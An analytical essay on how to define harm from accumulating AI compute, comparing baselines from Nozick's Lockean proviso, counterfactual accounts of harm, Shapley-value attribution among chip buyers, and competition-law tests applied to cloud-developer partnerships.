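*The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso*, a paper in the *European Journal of Political Theory*, describes two ways interpreters have read Nozick. Some compare a person's situation with a world in which nobody owns anything, which is the no-ownership baseline. Others compare it with a world that lacks one particular holding but keeps the rest of the property system, which is close to the absence baseline.

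*You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, a chapter in a book defending a form of anarchism, shows how the two baselines differ with a case about a peanut farmer. She takes over an unowned field to grow peanuts. Her neighbour used to enjoy the field and is allergic to peanuts, so he loses the field and gains nothing from the crop. He is worse off than he would be without her farm, but much better off than he would be if no one owned property, because he eats food from many other private farms.

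The paper on demandingness argues that Nozick's baseline is a world without ownership, because he lists the benefits of a whole system of private property, such as more efficient production and a wider choice of employers. These would be irrelevant if only one holding were in question. The paper adds that hardly any holding of a scarce resource would pass the other test, although Nozick believed that free markets would not violate his proviso. It also notes that his examples always involve water or shelter, never someone who corners the world's emeralds.

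A weaker argument in the paper uses a case from Joachim Wündisch in which a third logging business claims a forest, the price of timber falls and two established loggers lose money. It would be strange if the newcomer owed them compensation, and the paper treats this as evidence against the one-holding comparison. But Nozick already excludes losses from competition, and this exclusion would protect the newcomer on either reading.

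Even if the paper is right about what Nozick meant, the no-ownership baseline may be a poor choice for judging harm from accumulated compute. In a world where nobody had ever owned anything, there would probably be no advanced chips to share. Almost anyone with an internet connection would be above the baseline, whether a developer held a hundredth of the world's chips or nearly all of them. That world's history would also be so different that nobody alive today would exist in it. The paper suggests comparing a person with someone sufficiently similar, which allows the test to be applied but makes its results even more of a guess.

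The baseline is low only for people who share in the benefits of property. The paper suggests that wild animals may not, nor, in part, may the people of Kiribati, whose islands the rising sea may cover. Many owners of cars and factories contribute to that loss, though perhaps none does enough alone to violate the proviso. In the paper's smaller version, Smith's and Jones's holdings together leave Adams £10,000 short of the baseline. The fairest solution is for Smith and Jones to split the bill, but Adams also reaches the baseline if one of them, or a stranger, pays it all. If nobody pays, both holdings are unjust. Several developers whose combined purchases left a hospital without computing power could be in the same position, and under this rule none of them could excuse its own holdings because the others had contributed to the shortage.

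Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) rejects the no-ownership comparison. The blog post argues that the correct comparison is with the status quo, and that Nozick's claim that the market makes nobody worse off then fails. An advantage of this prior-state baseline is that people can often observe how someone stood last year, whereas nobody can observe a world without property. But it doesn't apply to a company founded after a developer bought the chips, because that company had no earlier position to lose.

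### A world without the owner

*You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* argues for a fourth baseline, the closest possible world in which the owner never existed. It first objects that the no-ownership baseline counts the good that others do together with one person's act. A rude guest at a child's birthday party pushes cake into the child's face. She is upset, but she would still rather have had the party than no party. If the baseline were a world without the party, the guest would have done nothing wrong. The right comparison is with the same party without the guest.

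The argument applies well to AI. A developer might answer a rival's complaint about its chip purchases by pointing to what the rival has gained from the AI industry, such as free research, trained engineers and cheaper software. But most of those gains came from other people, and they don't excuse the developer's own purchases.

The chapter removes the owner, and not just her act, in order to test who is responsible for a loss. Suppose a bystander watches someone pour sand into a house and doesn't help to clean it up. He is not responsible for the sand, because it would still be there if he had never existed, even though the householder would be better off if he had helped. Now suppose somebody carries a woman into a doorway against her will and a fire then breaks out. She refuses to move, so a man inside cannot get out. Under a test that removed only actions, she would not be responsible,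 because she has not acted, but without her the doorway would be clear.

Removing a person from the baseline also removes the good she has done. If she cleans wind-blown sand out of a house and pours in a bucketful a few days later, the householder is no worse off than if she had never existed. The chapter corrects for this by keeping her earlier benefits in the baseline, so that the bucketful counts against her. With the same correction, a developer that gave away a useful model last year could not use that gift to offset the chips it denies to others this year.

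Nozick's footnote about precautions has a similar problem. If the careful owner had never existed, his water hole would have dried up with the others, so thirsty travellers are no worse off for his high prices. But they would be better off if he had looked after the water hole without claiming it. Whether he gets credit for the water therefore depends on whether the baseline removes him or only his ownership.

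### Cohen's two-person case

In all these comparisons, the person who complains does nothing differently herself. Cohen objects to that restriction with an example in which A and B live off open land that neither owns, without getting in each other's way. A gets *m* bushels of wheat and B gets *n*. A then takes so much of the land that B cannot live off the rest, and he offers B a wage of *n* + *p* to work for him. A is a good organiser and ends up with *m* + *q*, where *q* is greater than *p*.

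For a numerical version, let *m* and *n* both be 10, *p* be 1 and *q* be 5. A then has 15 bushels and B has 11. The other situations give these results:

| Situation compared with A's taking the land | A's bushels | B's bushels | Result for B, who actually has 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The land stays open to both | 10 | 10 | Gain of 1 |
| B takes it first and organises as well as A | 11 | 15 | Loss of 4 |
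| B takes it first and organises better than A | 16 | 17 | Loss of 6 |
| B takes it first but cannot organise | 10 | 10 | Gain of 1 |
| A and B own it jointly and split the gain from A's organising | 13 | 13 | Loss of 2 |

Nozick looks only at the first row, where B gains a bushel, so A's taking satisfies the proviso. Cohen asks why B should have to accept a rule of first come, first served. B may have held back from taking the land out of regard for A, in which case A profits from being more ruthless. The third row is worse for Nozick, because both would have more wheat if B had taken the land, yet the proviso still protects A's claim. It would protect A even if B were the only organiser and did all the planning for the same wage of 11, so it doesn't require owners to add any value to what they take.

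The second and third rows resemble the replacement baseline, except that the replacement is the person with the complaint. The comparison would matter to a smaller AI laboratory that could have used a developer's chips equally well. It would not help a customer who could never have run a data centre, because she belongs in the fourth row.

The last row assumes that the land starts out jointly owned rather than unowned. Cohen distinguishes unowned land, which anyone may use, from jointly owned land, which nobody may fence off without the others' consent. A joint owner can refuse a deal that would benefit her and hold out for a better one. In the table, A's organising raises the total from 20 bushels to 26, and an even split of the extra 6 gives each of them 13. The even split is only an illustration, since Cohen says only that B would probably bargain for more than A first offered. Nozick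 needs the land to be unowned at the start, and Cohen complains that he never argues that it was.

Cohen admits that people hardly own themselves under joint ownership, because they can do almost nothing without using some part of the world and would need everyone's permission to use it. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, a reply to Cohen, argues that joint ownership would deprive self-ownership of substance in every case, while private property does so only in Cohen's peculiar example of a world with two people, one of whom owns everything.

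The philosopher Michael Otsuka, whom Mises Wire quotes, extends the two-person objection to any number of people: under Nozick's test, one person could take all the land, provided he paid everyone else a wage that left them no worse off than before. The table counts only wheat, so it leaves out that B now has to follow A's orders. Cohen notes that Nozick's defenders tend to overlook this loss, but he sets it aside to show that Nozick's test fails even without it.

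Cohen concludes that if B may point to any of these alternatives, hardly any property right will pass the Lockean test. Someone would always have done better under another arrangement, and excluding that arrangement would often be arbitrary. Some alternatives can reasonably be excluded, such as a society in which everyone is the slave of its tallest member, but enough remain that every economic system fails, including socialist ones. He therefore gives up the Lockean test for whole systems and considers replacements, including John Rawls's difference principle, which compares the worst-off people in each system, whoever they are.

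Suppose Ann has 5 and Bob has 10 under one system, while Ann has 9 and Bob has 4 under another. Both systems fail a Lockean test that allows both comparisons, since Ann would prefer the second and Bob the first. The difference principle selects the first because its worst-off member has 5 rather than 4. The principle offers a reason for leaving Ann with 5, which is that raising her to 9 would leave Bob with less than she has now. But it doesn't determine whether anyone has harmed her, as a definition of harm must.

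### Whether a strict proviso permits any ownership

*You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* reaches a conclusion as sweeping as Cohen's without considering what B might have done with the land. Its version of the proviso compares how others would fare if everybody respected the owner's claims with how they would fare if the owner had never existed. Most useful things are scarce, so a person who must keep off them loses something. Defenders of property answer that owners often improve what they take, and David Schmidtz adds that owners also conserve it. If a fishpond is open to everyone, people may empty it within weeks, but an owner who limits the catch can sell fish for years.

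The chapter replies that a claim violates the proviso if it leaves even one person worse off. A visitor who wants fish only this month would have done better at the open pond, so the owner's claim violates it. A claim to land also violates it if a single walker would like to cross the land and gains nothing from its development.

The chapter also argues from what owners may do later. An explorer claims a waterfall where a hiker would like to swim every morning. If the explorer bans swimming completely and the hiker obeys, she is better off than if no one had claimed the waterfall, because her sunscreen would have spoiled the only drinking water. But the explorer may waive the ban for one day. The hiker then swims once, drinks spoiled water ever after and may never swim again. Owners can almost always drop the restrictions that help other people and keep the ones that hurt them, so the chapter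 requires that no such choice leave anyone worse off. Practically no claim to an external resource meets this requirement.

People's own bodies do pass the test, which explains the chapter's title. If someone refuses to give up a kidney, the patient who needed it is no worse off than if that person had never existed. This reasoning seems to excuse a developer that refuses to share a capability only it could have built, but not one that keeps others from getting chips that would exist even if the developer didn't.

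These results are less drastic for a definition of harm than for a theory of ownership. The chapter is about whether the fishpond's owner has any right to the pond, and one disappointed visitor is enough to defeat that right. If the question is only whom the owner has harmed, the answer is that one visitor, and by a small amount. Nozick's rule on compensation would then let the owner pay the visitor and keep the pond.

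Defenders of private property also reply that private use usually advances other people's interests. *Locke and Nozick on the Justification of Property* points out that Locke himself took great pains to show this. Schmidtz extends the point to later generations, since Americans today live decades longer than the settlers who first claimed land at Jamestown. This is good evidence for property as a system, but it doesn't answer the peanut farmer's neighbour, whose complaint is about one field.

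Another reply is to weaken the rights, so that an owner has only those claims that could never leave anyone worse off, however she used them. The chapter objects that there might be too few such claims to resemble ownership. For chips, this might mean that a developer could run its data centre but not leave it idle while others were short of chips, which would still leave it with substantial rights.

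Some libertarians start from self-ownership and drop the proviso, regarding any condition about other people's welfare as ad hoc. According to the chapter, one person could then claim the whole Earth and oblige everyone else to starve. Some of these libertarians recognize the problem and adjust their theories to prevent it.

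## Testing whether one developer made the difference

Most of the property cases have a single taker, so it is clear who made the others worse off. AI compute has several large buyers, so a start-up may fall below a baseline even if no single developer could have prevented this by buying less. A definition of harm therefore needs a test for whether one developer made the difference.

The counterfactual comparative account, the best-known theory of harm in philosophy, applies the but-for test to a person's welfare. An act harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) answers five objections to the account. The two that matter most for accumulation are that someone else may have been about to do the same thing, and that the account can make a mere failure to help look like a harm.

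### The account as a formula

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define the expected harm of a decision relative to a default decision:

Ω(*d₁*, *d₀*, *c*) = E[ max(0, *Y*(*d₀*) − *Y*(*d₁*)) | *c* ]

- *d₁* is the decision under judgement, such as D buying 30 units of compute.
- *d₀* is the default decision, such as D buying none.
- *c* is the context in which D decides, such as the current supply of chips.
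- *Y*(*d₁*) and *Y*(*d₀*) are how the affected person fares under each decision: 1 if well, 0 if badly.
- max(0, …) keeps losses and drops gains, so a gain in one case doesn't cancel a loss in another.
- E[… | *c*] is the average over everything still uncertain in that context, weighted by probability.

*Y*(*d₀*) and *Y*(*d₁*) correspond to *w* and *a* in the earlier schema. Nobody can observe both for the same person, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate the harm. Suppose a start-up has a 70% chance of getting the compute it needs if D buys nothing, and a 50% chance if D buys 30 units. The expected harm is at least 0.2, the fall in the start-up's chances. It could be as high as 0.5 if D's purchase sometimes gets the start-up compute it would otherwise lack, perhaps by prompting a chipmaker to expand, but more often deprives it of compute it would otherwise get. The paper's theorem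 on these limits appears to contain a slip. As printed, it uses the chance of doing well under *d₁* where the definition requires the chance of doing badly, so a decision that left someone certain to do well either way would count as maximally harmful.

Bellot and his co-authors want to infer how much harm an AI system expects its own decisions to do, so their probabilities come from the system's internal model of the world. A regulator would instead use its own estimate of how the market would have developed. In either case, somebody has to supply *d₀*, because the formula does not determine it.

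### Who chooses the default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, also use a default action, and they explain its role with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% survive. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 harms nobody, but Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, who would have recovered without it.

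Richens and his co-authors leave the choice of default action to the practitioner and offer no general method for making it. If clinical guidelines call for Treatment 1 and a doctor gives no treatment, the natural default is Treatment 1, so the doctor may have harmed the patient. A bystander who does nothing has taken his default action, so he has not harmed the patient.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, attach the default to the outcome instead. They set a default level of welfare. An act harms someone if she ends up below that level and the act, compared with some available alternative, caused her to be there and not somewhere better. They give no general recipe for the level either, and regard it as an advantage that people who disagree about harm can trace their disagreement to it. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same authors measure the size of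 the harm:

harm = max(0, min(default level, level under the alternative) − actual level)

The definition uses whichever alternative makes the harm largest. If B's default is 8 units of compute, D could at best have left it with 7, and B has 6, then the harm is 1 rather than 2, because D isn't responsible for the unit it could never have provided.

Beckers and colleagues reject "no treatment" as the default in the medical case, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. They take a cure as the default and compare all the options at once. Treatment 1 then harms the 16% of patients who die but would have survived with Treatment 2, and Treatment 2 harms 20%. Richens and his co-authors had put the figures at zero and 10%.

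A default action based on normal practice has a similar defect. If the default is to buy as much compute as large developers usually buy, a developer that does so harms nobody by definition, even if start-ups close as a result. Beckers and colleagues make this objection using the example of a doctor who treats a patient according to the guidelines, after which the patient dies of a rare allergic reaction. Richens and his co-authors reply that the natural default in that case is no treatment. That default gives the right verdict, but whoever chose it already knew which verdict it had to produce.

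A rule can fix in advance the default against which a developer's actions are compared. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing the side effects of AI agents' actions like insurance, with a safe default for each action written into the contract. The operator then can't choose a more favorable comparison after seeing the charge. A law on accumulation could likewise state the default before anyone buys chips.

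The default also has to stay the same from one decision to the next. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show why with a hypothetical tuberculosis case in which they rank outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 for one-sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
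| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak ones than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. In the same way, a regulator that compared each new plan for allocating compute only with the last one could approve two changes and leave most users worse off than under the original plan. This cycle arises from counting how many people lose while ignoring how much they lose. By average rank, the three options are equal.

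### Someone else would have done it

Philosophers call it preemption when one act causes a loss that another act was about to cause anyway. Under the but-for test, D does no harm in such a case, just as D did none under the replacement baseline when another buyer was waiting for the same chips. In an example from Richens and his co-authors, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. By the same reasoning, Alice did not harm Bob, because he would have lost the clubs anyway, but very few people would agree.

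The usual fix is to hold the other person's actual conduct constant. Eve did not rob Bob, so the comparison should be with a world in which neither Alice nor Eve robs him and he has his clubs. Richens and his co-authors call harm measured this way path-specific harm, because it leaves out the path by which Alice's act affected Eve's. For chips, this means assuming that the waiting buyer would not have bought them, which amounts to using the absence baseline.

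The two groups disagree about when to hold other people's conduct fixed. Richens and his co-authors let the practitioner decide case by case. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the practitioner a lot of freedom to tailor the result, and use a general definition of causation from Halpern's earlier work. Under this definition, an act is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it while some set of other facts stayed as they actually were.

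Richens and colleagues reply with a case that this definition wrongly counts as harm. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer swims out to him, and the other will shoot him if the officer stays on the bank. The officer stays and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. This seems to me the stronger of the two objections, although it leaves open how a practitioner should choose in harder cases.

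Such cases also arise when a person does something bad that prevents something worse. In one story, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In another, Alice shoots Bob before Eve can torture him to death. The two stories have the same causal structure, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and his co-authors hold Eve's conduct fixed only in the theft, because Alice fired the shot to change what Eve would do. AI companies sometimes argue similarly that rivals' models limit what their own restraint could achieve. Whether a developer resembles the thief or the shooter would then depend partly on why it bought the chips.

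Whether the developer made the difference also depends on what else it could have done. Beckers and colleagues discuss a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger Bob, to avoid a worse collision. If the car could only steer or carry on, it harmed Bob, but its maker can defend the choice because carrying on would have been worse. Bob claims he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him, and with this third option the defence fails. A developer might likewise say that its only options were to buy the chips or leave them to a more reckless rival. A critic could reply that it might have bought them and rented half to other users. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* treats the choice of alternatives as the main issue for preemption generally, and argues that a verdict should depend only on the alternatives relevant to the question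 at hand. Anyone drafting a law would still have to list those alternatives.

### Refusing to share

The counterfactual account also has trouble distinguishing harm from a failure to benefit. In a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, retold in *Harm* (*Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed Robin, though it is more natural to say that he merely failed to benefit him. Klocksiem (2022), in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account*, counts such omissions among the account's most serious challenges.

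Both groups answer by appealing to a default. Batman had no duty to give Robin anything, so the default is that Robin gets no clubs. In a variation by Richens and his co-authors, Bob has already paid for his clubs and a shop clerk withholds them. The default is then that Bob gets the clubs, so the clerk harms him. Beckers and colleagues add a case without a contract, in which Robin is a caddy and Batman has given him new clubs at the start of every season. They find it plausible that Batman harms Robin by stopping. They also think that leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

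These cases help to sort refusals by a developer:

- A start-up that has never had access to a developer's best model is like Robin in the original story. Refusing it access is a failure to benefit.
- A customer that has paid for compute and doesn't receive it is like Bob in the shop.
- A university laboratory that has received free computing time every year for ten years is like the caddy. It may have a complaint if the developer stops, though a rule that recognised the complaint would give developers a reason never to start.

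The two definitions can also give different results when someone refuses to help. In an example from Richens and his co-authors, Alice keeps her golf clubs, as she is entitled to, and Eve then robs Bob. Eve would have left Bob alone if he had been holding a club. They argue that the definition by Beckers and colleagues wrongly counts Alice as harming Bob. A similar case would arise if an AI developer declined to lend its best cyber-defence model to a hospital, and hackers then broke into the hospital's systems. Under Richens's definition, the developer has only failed to benefit the hospital, provided the default is that the hospital doesn't have the model. Under the other definition, the refusal could count as harm, since the attack leaves the hospital worse off than normal and the loan would have prevented it.

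Compute complicates this because a developer with idle chips has bought them and now refuses to share them. If a start-up complains about the refusal, the natural default is that people keep what they own, so the developer has only failed to help. But if the start-up complains about the purchase, the default is that the developer didn't buy the chips, and the same shortage can count as a harm. As in Nozick's example of the drug researcher, someone who wants a capability built from plentiful inputs can't make the second complaint.

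The reliance on duties also makes it circular to justify a new duty by pointing to harm. If refusing access is a harm only because the developer already had a duty to share, the harm can't be the reason for imposing that duty. The legislator needs another reason, such as the start-up's need or the public benefit of more competition.

### Worse than before, or badly off

Some philosophers avoid hypothetical worlds by using a temporal account of harm, which compares the person with her own past, as the prior-state baseline does. *What it means for an event to harm* combines this comparison with a causal test, and rejects the simple but-for view of causation. The temporal account handles preemption fairly well, because B has lost its chips even if someone else was about to take them. But it works badly when B is growing. If B rises from 10 units to 12 but would have reached 20 without D's purchases,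 B isn't worse off than before, so it doesn't count as harmed.

Richens and his co-authors discuss an event-based account that covers some of these cases. It counts both losing a quantity of some good and being kept from gaining it as harms, so B suffers a harm by missing out on the extra 8 units. They object that the account doesn't attribute harm to a particular cause, so it would treat money that an AI assistant lost for its user the same as money the user lost when the market fell.

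Non-comparative accounts define harm by a list of bad states, without comparing the outcome to a baseline. For the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, one person harms another by causing pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. In a case from Seana Shiffrin, a rescuer breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her from a river. Harman's account explains why it is natural to say that the rescuer harmed her, even though she is far better off than if she had drowned. A clinic that saves money with a developer's models but exposes its patients' records might be in a similar position.

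Richens and his co-authors reply that many harms leave people in good states. If someone steals half of a lottery jackpot, the winner is still rich. By the same reasoning, a large cloud company could lose a tenth of its chips to fraud without being badly off. They add that saying someone "caused" a bad state usually relies on an implicit counterfactual comparison. A rule based on a list of bad states would work much like a sufficiency baseline. It would protect a hospital that can't run its software, but not a well-funded rival that has to delay a training run.

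### Three buyers and a loss of 90

The but-for test fails when a shortage has several causes, even if nobody is waiting to take a buyer's place. Suppose the supply of compute is 100 units and other users need 60, which leaves 40 to spare. Three developers order 30 each at the same moment. The market could absorb one of these orders, but any two push demand above supply. The other users then lose a total of $90 million through higher prices and cancelled work. To keep the arithmetic simple, the loss is the same with two developers as with three.

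If one developer had stayed away, the other two would still have brought demand to 120 and the loss would still have been 90. Because the loss is overdetermined in this way, the but-for test assigns each developer 0.

Holding other facts fixed doesn't help here, because those facts are the other two orders, which are enough to cause the shortage. Under the definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use, any pair of orders is a cause, and each developer's order is only part of one. Neil Feit and other philosophers similarly hold that a group of events can do harm that none of them does alone. This gives a sensible answer for the three developers together, but it doesn't divide the 90 among them.

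The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, does divide it. It imagines the developers joining the market one at a time, notes how much each adds to the loss when it joins, and averages over every possible order:

developer's share = average over all orders of (loss just after it joins − loss just before)

Three developers can join in six orders. The second to join adds 90, and the first and third add nothing. Each developer comes second in two of the six orders, so its share is (2 × 90) ÷ 6 = 30.

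Changing the orders shows how the methods differ:

| Orders, with 40 units to spare | But-for test | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30 and 30 | 0, 0 and 0 | 30, 30 and 30 |
| 30 and 30 | 90 and 90 | 45 and 45 |
| 40, 30 and 1 | 90, 0 and 0 | 60, 15 and 15 |

With two developers, each could have prevented the whole loss of 90, so the but-for test assigns 90 to each, a total of 180. When a third developer joins, the test assigns the original two 0, although neither has changed what it does. A rule based on this test would therefore be most lenient in the most crowded markets. In the last row, the but-for test assigns the whole loss to the largest developer, because only its absence would have prevented the shortage. The Shapley value assigns it two-thirds. It also assigns the developer that ordered one unit as much as the one that ordered 30, because each causes the shortage only when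 it is added second, right after the largest developer.

The but-for test holds each developer responsible only for what its own restraint would have changed, and so never for a loss it could not have prevented. The test also helps a developer decide whether to hold back. Courts use a version of it in competition cases. A rule writer who chooses this test must accept that the harms attributed to individual developers may not add up to the actual loss.

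The Shapley value guarantees that the developers' shares add up to the total harm. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) use it in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* to divide blame within a group, and report that Ferey and Dehez found it gave reasonable results in tort cases where the damage from one act depends on earlier ones. But a developer's share no longer matches how much difference it could have made. In the first row, a developer that stays away reduces its own share from 30 to 0 and raises the others' from 30 to 45 each, while the users still lose 90.

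The calculation also requires the loss for every combination of developers, including those that never occurred. There are eight combinations for three developers and 1,024 for ten. The calculation gives every ordering of the developers equal weight, so it ignores who bought first. It also assumes that responsibility can be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern note that some philosophers deny this, and suggest that the law sometimes treats each sufficiently responsible party as fully to blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports another objection, that people who contribute more to a shared task may receive more of the blame.

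The Shapley value also requires a choice of baseline. The example treats the other users' 60 units as given and measures only what the developers add. But if those users had wanted nothing, the developers' 90 units would have fitted within the supply. If the other users count as a fourth participant, their share of the loss is 45 and each developer's falls to 15. Most people would find it odd to attribute half of the loss to its victims, but this is because they assume that the users had a prior claim to the 60 units, which the formula doesn't establish.

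A rule writer could instead regulate the developers as a group by capping their combined orders at 40 units. This would prevent the loss without dividing it among them, but the rule writer would still have to decide how many of the 40 units each developer could order.

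## How competition law decides when size does harm

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, already limits how companies acquire and use large market shares. In the United States and the European Union, size alone is generally lawful. A developer that wins most customers because its models are better has broken no rule. An authority has a case only if it can show that a company's conduct harmed competition, for example through an agreement with rivals, the purchase of a competitor or the misuse of a dominant position.

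Competition law compares a market with the one that would exist without the challenged conduct. This is close to the replacement baseline, since it allows for how rivals and customers would have responded, but it removes only that conduct. Suppose a developer with 30% of a market buys a rival with 10%. A court compares the result with a market in which the developer didn't make the purchase but still has about 30%. Both sides of the comparison include the growth that took the developer to 30%, so the comparison doesn't measure the effects of that growth.

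### The steps of a competition case

Authorities usually start by defining the market, meaning the products that customers treat as substitutes. They often imagine one company selling all the products being considered and work out whether it could profitably raise the price by about 5%. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for AI coding assistants and serving each of them costs $8, so the monthly profit is $120 million. At $21 the profit per customer rises from $12 to $13, so the increase is profitable only if at least 9.23 million or so customers stay. If more than about 770,000 would switch to general chatbots or go back to writing code by hand, the market is wider than coding assistants.

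This first step, defining the market, can decide the case, because a narrower market gives the same company a larger share. OpenAI has an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute, which is far from dominance if the market is computing capacity. Its share of a market for consumer chatbots could be much larger. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) told the US Department of Justice that policymakers may be wrong to assume that generative AI services occupy narrow markets.

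The second step is to establish market power, the ability to raise prices or exclude rivals without losing too much business. Courts rely heavily on market shares. As Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, point out, a share above a threshold can make a firm dominant, and an index of concentration can decide whether a merger gets a closer look. European courts normally presume dominance at about 50%, and American courts usually look for more. The standard index for mergers is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in the market:

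HHI = *s₁*² + *s₂*² + … + *sₙ*²

Five developers with market shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent have an index of 2,250. If the two smallest merge, the index rises by 300 to 2,550. The merger guidelines that the US agencies published in 2023 presume harm when a merger takes the index above 1,800 and adds more than 100, though the companies may rebut the presumption. If instead the largest developer takes ten percentage points from the second largest by selling a better model, the index also reaches 2,550, but there is no merger to review. Ordinary purchases of chips don't normally require merger review either.

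The third step is to identify the conduct. The usual candidates are exclusive contracts, selling one product only with another, pricing below cost to drive out rivals, and refusing to supply. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), quotes Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, who worries about a dominant cloud provider favouring its own AI products through lower prices, preferential access to compute or bundling.

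The authority then estimates what would have happened without the conduct (the counterfactual) and measures the effect against it. Suppose a dominant cloud company signs an exclusive contract with a leading developer, and over the next year the price other developers pay for an hour on a chip rises from $2.00 to $2.60. If a general shortage would have pushed the price to $2.50 anyway, the contract accounts for only 10 cents of the 60-cent increase. In a merger case, the authority has to forecast what would happen both with and without the merger. If the company for sale would have closed within a year whoever bought it, the merger may leave its customers no worse off. By the same reasoning, a thief who takes golf clubs just before another thief would have taken them causes no harm under the but-for test.

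### Harm to a competitor and harm to competition

Competition authorities distinguish between harm to a competitor and harm to competition. Suppose a developer finds a cheaper way to run its models and halves its prices, and three start-ups close. The price cut has left each start-up worse off, but competition law normally finds no harm here, because customers pay less for the same service. Nozick's shoemaker likewise had no complaint against his new competitor. The start-ups' closure would matter if it let the developer raise prices later or stop improving its models.

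The consumer-welfare standard, which has guided American courts since about the late 1970s, defines harm as a loss to customers in price, quality, choice or innovation. Critics argue that it misses harms caused by market structure, such as dependence on a few suppliers and the difficulty of starting a new firm. A 2024 study, updated in cep's *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, warned that high fixed costs, switching costs and vertical integration, in which one company operates at several stages of production, could concentrate market power in ways that threaten democratic values and European digital sovereignty as well as economic efficiency. Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, economists whom Bologa quotes, describe a "double harm" from market power in AI: lower wages for displaced workers and higher prices for AI.

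The two views conflict when concentration lowers prices. Suppose one developer could serve a whole country for $10 a month per user, while five smaller ones would each have to charge $12. The consumer-welfare standard favors the single developer, at least until it uses its position to raise prices. A structural critic would prefer the five, partly because customers could leave any of them and partly because no single company would have so much influence. Defenders of the consumer-welfare standard can reply that every user would pay $24 more a year for protection against something that may never happen.

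Counting innovation is a harder problem for the consumer-welfare standard. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* warns that more innovation is not necessarily better for people, since some new products mainly extract value from consumers or other producers. A tally of model releases would count these products as gains.

### Cloud companies and the developers they fund

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, ordered companies to provide documents so it could study three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its technology staff presented the findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, Microsoft had publicly reported investing $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had reported investing $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

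The terms varied between partnerships. The cloud companies received equity and rights to a share of revenue, and in some cases exclusive or preferential treatment, board seats or a right to be consulted. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services, which the staff called circular spending, and got discounted compute in return. The partners could also share engineers, training data and plans for new chips, and the cloud companies could see financial and technical information about developers whose models competed with their own.

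FTC staff listed several risks to watch. A cloud company might limit the compute it sells to developers other than its partner. A developer might find it hard to change clouds because of exclusivity clauses or the cost of adapting its software. An investor might use what it learned from its partner to build competing products. The first risk is an example of foreclosure, which means shutting rivals out of an input or market they need to compete.

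Whether a cloud company would profit from foreclosure depends on how much it gains from its partner's success. A simple condition for refusing to sell compute to a rival developer is:

*s* × *G* + *C* > *L*

Here *G* is the extra profit the partner makes when the rival is short of compute, *s* is the cloud company's share of that profit, *C* is the cloud company's own profit on the extra services its partner then buys, and *L* is the profit it gives up by refusing to supply the rival. Suppose *G* is $200 million, *L* is $100 million and *C* is zero. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27%. With a 27% stake, the cloud company would gain $54 million and lose $100 million by refusing, so it would keep selling to the rival. But if the partner also has to buy its cloud services from the investor, and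 this raises *C* to $60 million, the gain becomes $114 million and refusing becomes profitable. When chips are scarce, *L* may be close to zero because another customer will rent the chips the rival wanted.

A motive for foreclosure doesn't prove that it happened, or that anyone was worse off. Judging harm also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Without the partnership, Anthropic or OpenAI might have had less money and weaker models. Comparing the partnership with the same investment minus the exclusivity and spending requirements would isolate the terms that critics object to. A third possibility is that the developer could have signed with a different large cloud company, leaving outsiders no better off.

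Sharma argues that the authorities already have grounds to act. He cites an email disclosed in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI, in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said his worst case was OpenAI leaving Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's. Sharma takes this as evidence that Microsoft invested to protect its cloud business, and he says the minority stake fits the merger guideline on partial acquisitions. The email supports his account of the motive, but it also suggests that without Microsoft's money, OpenAI might have moved to another very large supplier, so smaller clouds would not necessarily have gained.

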